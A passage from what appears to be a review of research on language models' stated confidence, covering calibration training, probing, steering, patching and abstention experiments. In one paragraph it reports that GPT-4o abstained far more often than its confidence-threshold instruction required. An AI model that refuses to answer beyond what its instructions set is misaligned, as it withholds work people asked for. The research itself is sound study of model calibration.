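Irrelevant instructions can also change stated confidence. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages, and found that the models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these groups. Confidence could still track uncertainty within any one format or role, but confidence scores aren't comparable between prompts that use different formats or roles.

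### What training for calibration shows

Developers could try to solve these problems by training models to state better-calibrated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, did this by rewarding a model according to its answer and its stated confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the average reward is

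$$q(2p - p^2) - (1 - q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when p equals q. A model that states its true chance of being correct therefore earns the most.

Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Always reporting 36% confidence would have given a score of about 0.23, so the model learned more than its average accuracy.

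A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated and has a high AUROC may have learned only which questions are hard. Xia and colleagues' simulation showed that this can be enough to produce both results. Hard questions may also be recognisable from their wording alone. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question, without access to the models' internal activity, to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree more than usual. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.89 for most combinations of model and factual test.

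Guo and colleagues argue that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. Before training, the model's internal activity favoured high confidence for both correct and wrong answers. Afterwards, the activity for wrong answers shifted towards low confidence, while the model's internal representations stayed largely the same, so the model probably did not have to learn a completely new skill. But a pretrained model probably also represents how obscure a question is, and training could have connected stated confidence to obscurity instead of to the quality of the particular answer.

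They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. This experiment offers a better chance of separating the two explanations. A correct answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned nothing with one. Under these rewards, the model should write the marker when its chance of being correct is below 57%. After training, it marked 59% of its wrong answers, up from 38%.

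The first marker could appear anywhere in the response. A model that judged only the question's difficulty could have written it at the start, so this pattern suggests that the model responded to something in its reasoning, though that might be only the appearance of an obscure name.

### A negative result and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state how often it would get a question right. Before training, 97.7% of its confidence reports were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.55. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer with that target.

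The preregistered version used only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This version failed, with AUROC on new questions falling to 0.51 and accuracy dropping from 57% to 50%. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of when to report low confidence. Under the rules set in advance, the study should have stopped after this result.

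In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.77, higher than the 0.70 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token. When he shuffled the targets between questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.50, so practice with the format alone can't explain the improvement. Accuracy fell to 50% again.

The trained model's stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95%. Answers with 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those with 95% were right 77%. The reports were therefore informative but poorly calibrated, with an error of about 0.18.

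The improvement carried over weakly to MMLU, a different multiple-choice test, where the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy on that test rose from 54% to 77%, but the model also began writing its answers in a different format, so it is unclear what improved.

Even the successful version gives little evidence that the model evaluated its own answers. Each target described how often the model got a question right, so a model could match the targets perfectly by learning which questions it tends to get right, without judging whether a particular answer was better than its other attempts. Cacioli also checked whether confidence separated right from wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty, and found no reliable improvement. The AUROC rose by 0.18 for hard questions (interval −0.21 to 0.37) and fell by 0.23 for medium ones. For easy questions, confidence varied too little to test.

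The small model got 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so most questions didn't have both right and wrong answers to compare. Questions that a model gets right about half the time would allow a better test. If the model were more confident when it got the same question right than when it got it wrong, the question's difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

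## Language models: decoding and altering the signals behind stated confidence

Comparing stated confidence with accuracy or abstention shows how they are related, but not what produces the stated confidence. With an open-weight model, whose developers have published its trained parameters, anyone can run a copy, record its internal activity and change any part of that activity before the model responds. Researchers can therefore test whether stated confidence causally depends on internal uncertainty much more easily than in a brain, provided that the signal they change represents uncertainty.

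### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. The computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it.

A probe usually predicts a variable from a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations. It can find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also need interventions to test whether the model uses it.

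Steering is one way to alter the signals behind a model's stated confidence. It adds the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activity to the model's activity on a new question. If the model's confidence rating rises, activity in this direction can influence the rating.

In patching, researchers run the model normally and save its activity. They then run it again with part of the text replaced by uninformative values, which changes the output, and copy the saved activity back in at one position. If the original output returns, that position carried enough information to produce it.

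An activation swap copies a model's internal activity from one question to another. Suppose a model reports high confidence that the capital of France is Paris and low confidence in its answer about who won a minor prize in 1974. If researchers copy activity from the Paris trial into the prize trial and the confidence rating for the prize answer rises, the copied activity must carry information about confidence, because the prize question and its answer haven't changed.

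### A signal that forms before the request

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could do so while processing the answer and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by more than a hundred tokens of instructions for choosing one of ten confidence labels. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its label. Activity at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later.

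The researchers built a steering direction from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction couldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, but the effect there peaked in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the signal forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

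Patching gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the tokens of a confident answer with average values, the rating fell to the lowest label. Restoring the normal activity at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, but restoring it one token later brought back none. The damaged answer was still affecting every other position, which may help explain why the recovery was only partial.

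The swap experiment makes it unlikely that the line break stores only the answer, which the model then judges when someone asks for its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues copied line-break activity between questions of similar length, using 400 trials in each condition. Activity from low-confidence trials lowered high ratings, and activity from high-confidence trials raised low ones. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping activity between two trials with similar confidence. If the line break had stored only the answer, the copied activity would have represented an answer to a different question, and confidence should have fallen whichever trial the activity came from.

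To trace how information reached the rating, the researchers blocked particular tokens from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt in which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. So information from the answer seems to pass first to the line break and later to the colon.

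With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the instructions in between. Blocking all later tokens' access to the answer's last token changed about half of the ratings. When the line break alone kept its access, 20% changed. The line break is therefore an important route, but not the only one. Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied.

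These experiments show that the model's confidence ratings depend causally on an internal confidence signal. But the researchers identified that signal by its link with the ratings, so they still have to show that it reflects how good the model's information is.

### What the stored signal contains

Activity at the line break predicts much about the confidence rating that answer probability doesn't. To test whether the signal only summarises answer probability, Kumaran and colleagues used six summaries of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, such as their average and minimum. Together, the six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%. The exact share depends on how one fits the probe, since a differently tuned probe at the same position explained about 75% by itself.

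Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as in the second-order account. But the variation in ratings that activity at the line break predicts, and answer probability doesn't, may not reflect correctness. Suppose a model gives a higher rating whenever its answer is the name of a famous person. Activity at the line break would predict the increase and answer probability wouldn't, but the increase wouldn't make the ratings any better at identifying mistakes. In Gemma, stated confidence was no better than average answer probability at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

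The ratings were also somewhat unstable. The model's ratings when it first answered the questions correlated at only 0.63 with its ratings when it was shown the same questions and answers again. Some of what the probe predicts must therefore be specific to how the researchers asked for the ratings.

Answer probability is an imperfect measure of the evidence behind an answer because it also depends on wording. A model might assign nearly all its probability to the FBI but split it between the abbreviation and the full name. The answer it writes would then have a much lower probability, even though both wordings name the same agency. So part of the gap between answer probability and stated confidence may reflect this poor measure of first-order evidence rather than a separate evaluation.

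### Do accuracy and confidence point in different directions?

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity that predicts a model's accuracy with the activity that predicts its stated confidence. They studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For one probe, they asked the model only to answer each question, and predicted how often it would be right in 50 attempts. For the other, they asked it only to rate how likely it was to solve the problem, and predicted that rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

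Each probe's weights define a direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has reliable information about its own accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

The conclusion may be correct, but the angle is weak evidence for it, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, roughly the number in models of this size, about 99% of randomly chosen pairs have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, so a value this small would be expected even if the two directions were unrelated.

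A more serious problem is that perpendicular weights don't imply unrelated outputs. For probes with weights a and b, the cosine and the correlation r between their outputs are

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\;\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity. The two agree only if the features, the individual numbers in the activity, all vary equally and independently. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the same variance. One probe reads only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, with weights (0, 1). The weights are exactly perpendicular, but the outputs have a correlation of 0.99. Miao and Ungar used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so tends to spread them over features that nearly duplicate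 each other. That makes such an extreme case less likely, but it also means that the angle depends partly on the size of the penalty.

Their own results depend heavily on the method. When they defined each direction as the difference between average activity on high and low trials, the cosine reached 0.26, far more than chance would produce. The example with two features shows how both results can be true. Both features are high on the same trials, so the differences in average activity would be about (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which point almost the same way.

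When Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem in one response, the cosine between the directions based on averages fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but they recorded the activity before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. Preparing to solve the problem might have contributed.

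An appendix provides better evidence than comparing one direction with another. Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the activity. A probe could then no longer predict accuracy, but it kept 96–99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. Removing ten confidence directions left 72–96% of the ability to predict accuracy. If both predictions had relied on copies of the same signal, removing the directions for one would have damaged the other.

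This supports the claim that the two signals are largely separate, but it doesn't explain why. If a model's stated confidence is only loosely related to its accuracy, then probes that predict each one well must have loosely related outputs, however the model arranges the information. The separation inside the model is therefore partly the same fact as the poor match between confidence and accuracy, which can be observed without probes.

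### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar added or subtracted a confidence direction while the model rated its chance of solving a problem. Their steering results don't depend on the angle. The table shows average stated confidence on mathematics problems at the strongest settings in their main tests.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
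| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

Directions built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions, although the effect was much smaller in Qwen. Directions from the original models also worked in versions further trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained Llama, subtracting the direction cut stated confidence from 88% to 11%.

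At these settings, Miao and Ungar added a vector three-quarters as long as the average activity vector, compared with 6% or 15% in Kumaran and colleagues' main steering experiment. A change this large could disrupt a model in many ways. But general disruption wouldn't easily explain why steering in one direction raised confidence and steering in the other lowered it, in three models and on four sets of questions.

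It is less clear what the direction represents. To get both high and low ratings for the same question, Miao and Ungar added different notes to the prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another called it a capable problem solver. They then compared activity across ratings of the same question, which removes differences in difficulty but also most of what the model's uncertainty about the problem could contribute. The resulting direction may mainly reflect an instruction to sound confident. If so, something other than internal uncertainty can change the reported confidence, which counts against the view that reports depend only on that uncertainty.

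Miao and Ungar also corrected the reports by steering the model until its stated confidence on each question matched a probe's estimate of accuracy. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The models' internal activity therefore contains enough information for a well-calibrated report. But the researchers supplied the connection between the probe and the report, and printing the probe's estimate would have achieved the same result. The estimate also applied to the question as a whole, not to a particular answer.

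### When only the scale is wrong

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still separate right from wrong answers as well as a probe of its internal activity does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. A probe read the model's activity late in its reasoning and predicted whether the forecast would turn out to be correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But the two separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

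The problem with this model's reports therefore seems to be their scale. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. Relabelling 93% as 70% and 75% as 44% would correct both errors without changing the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC would stay the same. The probe had learned the right scale from thousands of forecasts marked correct or incorrect, but the stated confidence had not been corrected in this way. In a separate test on mathematics, with a model trained for calibration, the researchers recalibrated stated confidence. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

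Scale wasn't the only problem in GLM-4.5-Air, which hadn't had the forecasting training. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and the difference remained after the researchers removed trials in which the model had written a probability during its reasoning. The model's activity therefore contained information about correctness that its reports left out. In the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe was much better calibrated, but its advantage in AUROC was no longer significant after a similar check.

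The researchers also removed one news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, then had the 8-billion-parameter model forecast again. Over 1,792 changes, the size of the shift in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the shift in stated confidence, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that the reports track an internal estimate as the evidence changes. The written reasoning was a poorer guide, since in 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly changed the stated confidence, the reasoning changed no more than it normally varied.

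Much of this internal estimate may reflect the question rather than the particular forecast. Probes that read the model's activity before it began reasoning reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The model was right 86–94% of the time when an article in the prompt contained the answer and 26–33% of the time when none did. A probe could therefore partly predict whether the model was right by detecting whether the prompt contained the answer, without measuring how well the model had used it.

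### Steering the decision to abstain

If a confidence signal affects a model's behaviour, changing the signal should change which questions the model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B, using four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7% when steered towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% under low-confidence steering to 54% under high-confidence steering, as expected if the model was answering questions it would otherwise have avoided.

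The effect is large, but the steering direction may represent a tendency to pick the abstention option as well as confidence in the answer. The researchers built the direction by comparing trials according to how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The high-confidence group had a higher answer probability than the low-confidence group (64% compared with 29%), but it also had a lower probability of abstaining (12% compared with 27%).

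Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate a change in confidence from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the rule. But they measured the change in confidence as a shift in probability from abstaining to the best answer. Since the model chooses the most probable option, this measure is almost the same as the decision it is supposed to explain. Kumaran later avoided much of this problem in Gemma 4 by using a direction built from ratings that the model gave before it could abstain, and found a similar but smaller effect.

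They also varied the abstention rule without altering the model's internal activity, by telling GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. In the formula they fitted to its choices, the threshold at which the model abstained half the time was 1.80 times its answer probability minus 97.6, with both in percentage points and ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty. At an answer probability of 80%, GPT-4o would therefore abstain half the time when the threshold was about 46%, whereas a model following the instruction literally would switch from answering to abstaining at 80%. GPT-4o's abstentions thus depended on both its answer probability and the instruction, but it was much more cautious than the instruction required.

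Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they accounted for answer probability. This fits Kumaran's later proposal that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer.

### Recognising an error

Models can sometimes identify their own mistakes when they see their answers again. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. The model then judged whether each answer was correct and answered again. It accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

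The researchers argue that a first-order system couldn't do this. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so confidence based on the same probabilities would always favour the answer it had given. This argument works when there are only two options, because such confidence can't fall below 50%, but a trivia question has many possible answers. The most probable answer might have a probability of only 20%, and a first-order system could then correctly judge that its answer was probably wrong.

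Their comparison of predictors is more convincing. Answer probability predicted the model's verdict on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, answer probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence reached 0.737. So the model's ratings and verdicts share information that answer probability lacks. Answer probability is an imperfect measure of the first-order evidence, but this is the best evidence here for a separate evaluation of the answer.

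Activity at the line break after the answer predicted the verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.986. As with abstention, this is unsurprising, because the verdict is the model's own output. When the model replaced a wrong answer, a probe on this activity also predicted whether the replacement would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural measures did no better than chance. The probe's advantage is modest, but here it was predicting correctness rather than another judgement by the model.

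Patching showed that the activity at the line break has a causal role. When Kumaran and colleagues damaged the information in the answer, restoring this activity brought back the model's ability to detect errors. The line break thus contributes to both the confidence rating and the verdict. The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

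### Is the signal there before the answer?

The studies seem to conflict on whether activity just before a model answers shapes its stated confidence. In the trivia experiment on how models compute stated confidence, activity at the last token before the answer explained only about 20% of the variance in the later rating, and steering, patching and disrupting it had no effect on that rating. In the abstention study, activity at the equivalent position explained 39%, and the researchers regard it as the source of both stated confidence and answer probability.

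The tasks probably account for much of the difference. A model answering an open question has no answer to evaluate until it has written one. In the multiple-choice task, the model can compare all the options before it chooses. In that task, the model's activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of the variance in its stated confidence.

The two studies also tested different things. In the abstention study, steering changed a choice the model made immediately afterwards, in which it could abstain. The researchers didn't check whether the same steering would change a later confidence rating. Activity before a multiple-choice answer might therefore predict stated confidence without causing it. To test for a causal effect, researchers could steer the activity at that position, keep the answer fixed and then ask the model for a rating.

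Miao and Ungar asked models whether they could solve a problem, so the models could state a confidence without answering it. This is more like a person predicting whether they will remember something than judging an answer they have given. Models may rate a particular answer using confidence stored after the answer, but ratings of their general ability must come from somewhere else.

### Which models the findings cover

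Most of these experiments used open-weight models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters. Outside researchers can measure the answer probabilities of a model like GPT-4o, but they can't record or steer its internal activity, so nobody has published equivalent tests on the largest commercial models. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that larger models might represent confidence in more complicated ways. Three of the five main studies also share a lead author and rely heavily on Gemma 3 27B, so the five are not fully independent.

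Models that reason before answering may depend less on a single stored signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments with Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping activity at the line break after its answer still changed its stated confidence. But replacing that activity with an average had no more effect than doing the same at a control position, whereas in Gemma it had disrupted the ratings. Information about confidence built up during Magistral's reasoning and was about as easy to decode at the last reasoning token as at the line break. The model could probably still retrieve it from that earlier token when the activity at the line break was replaced.
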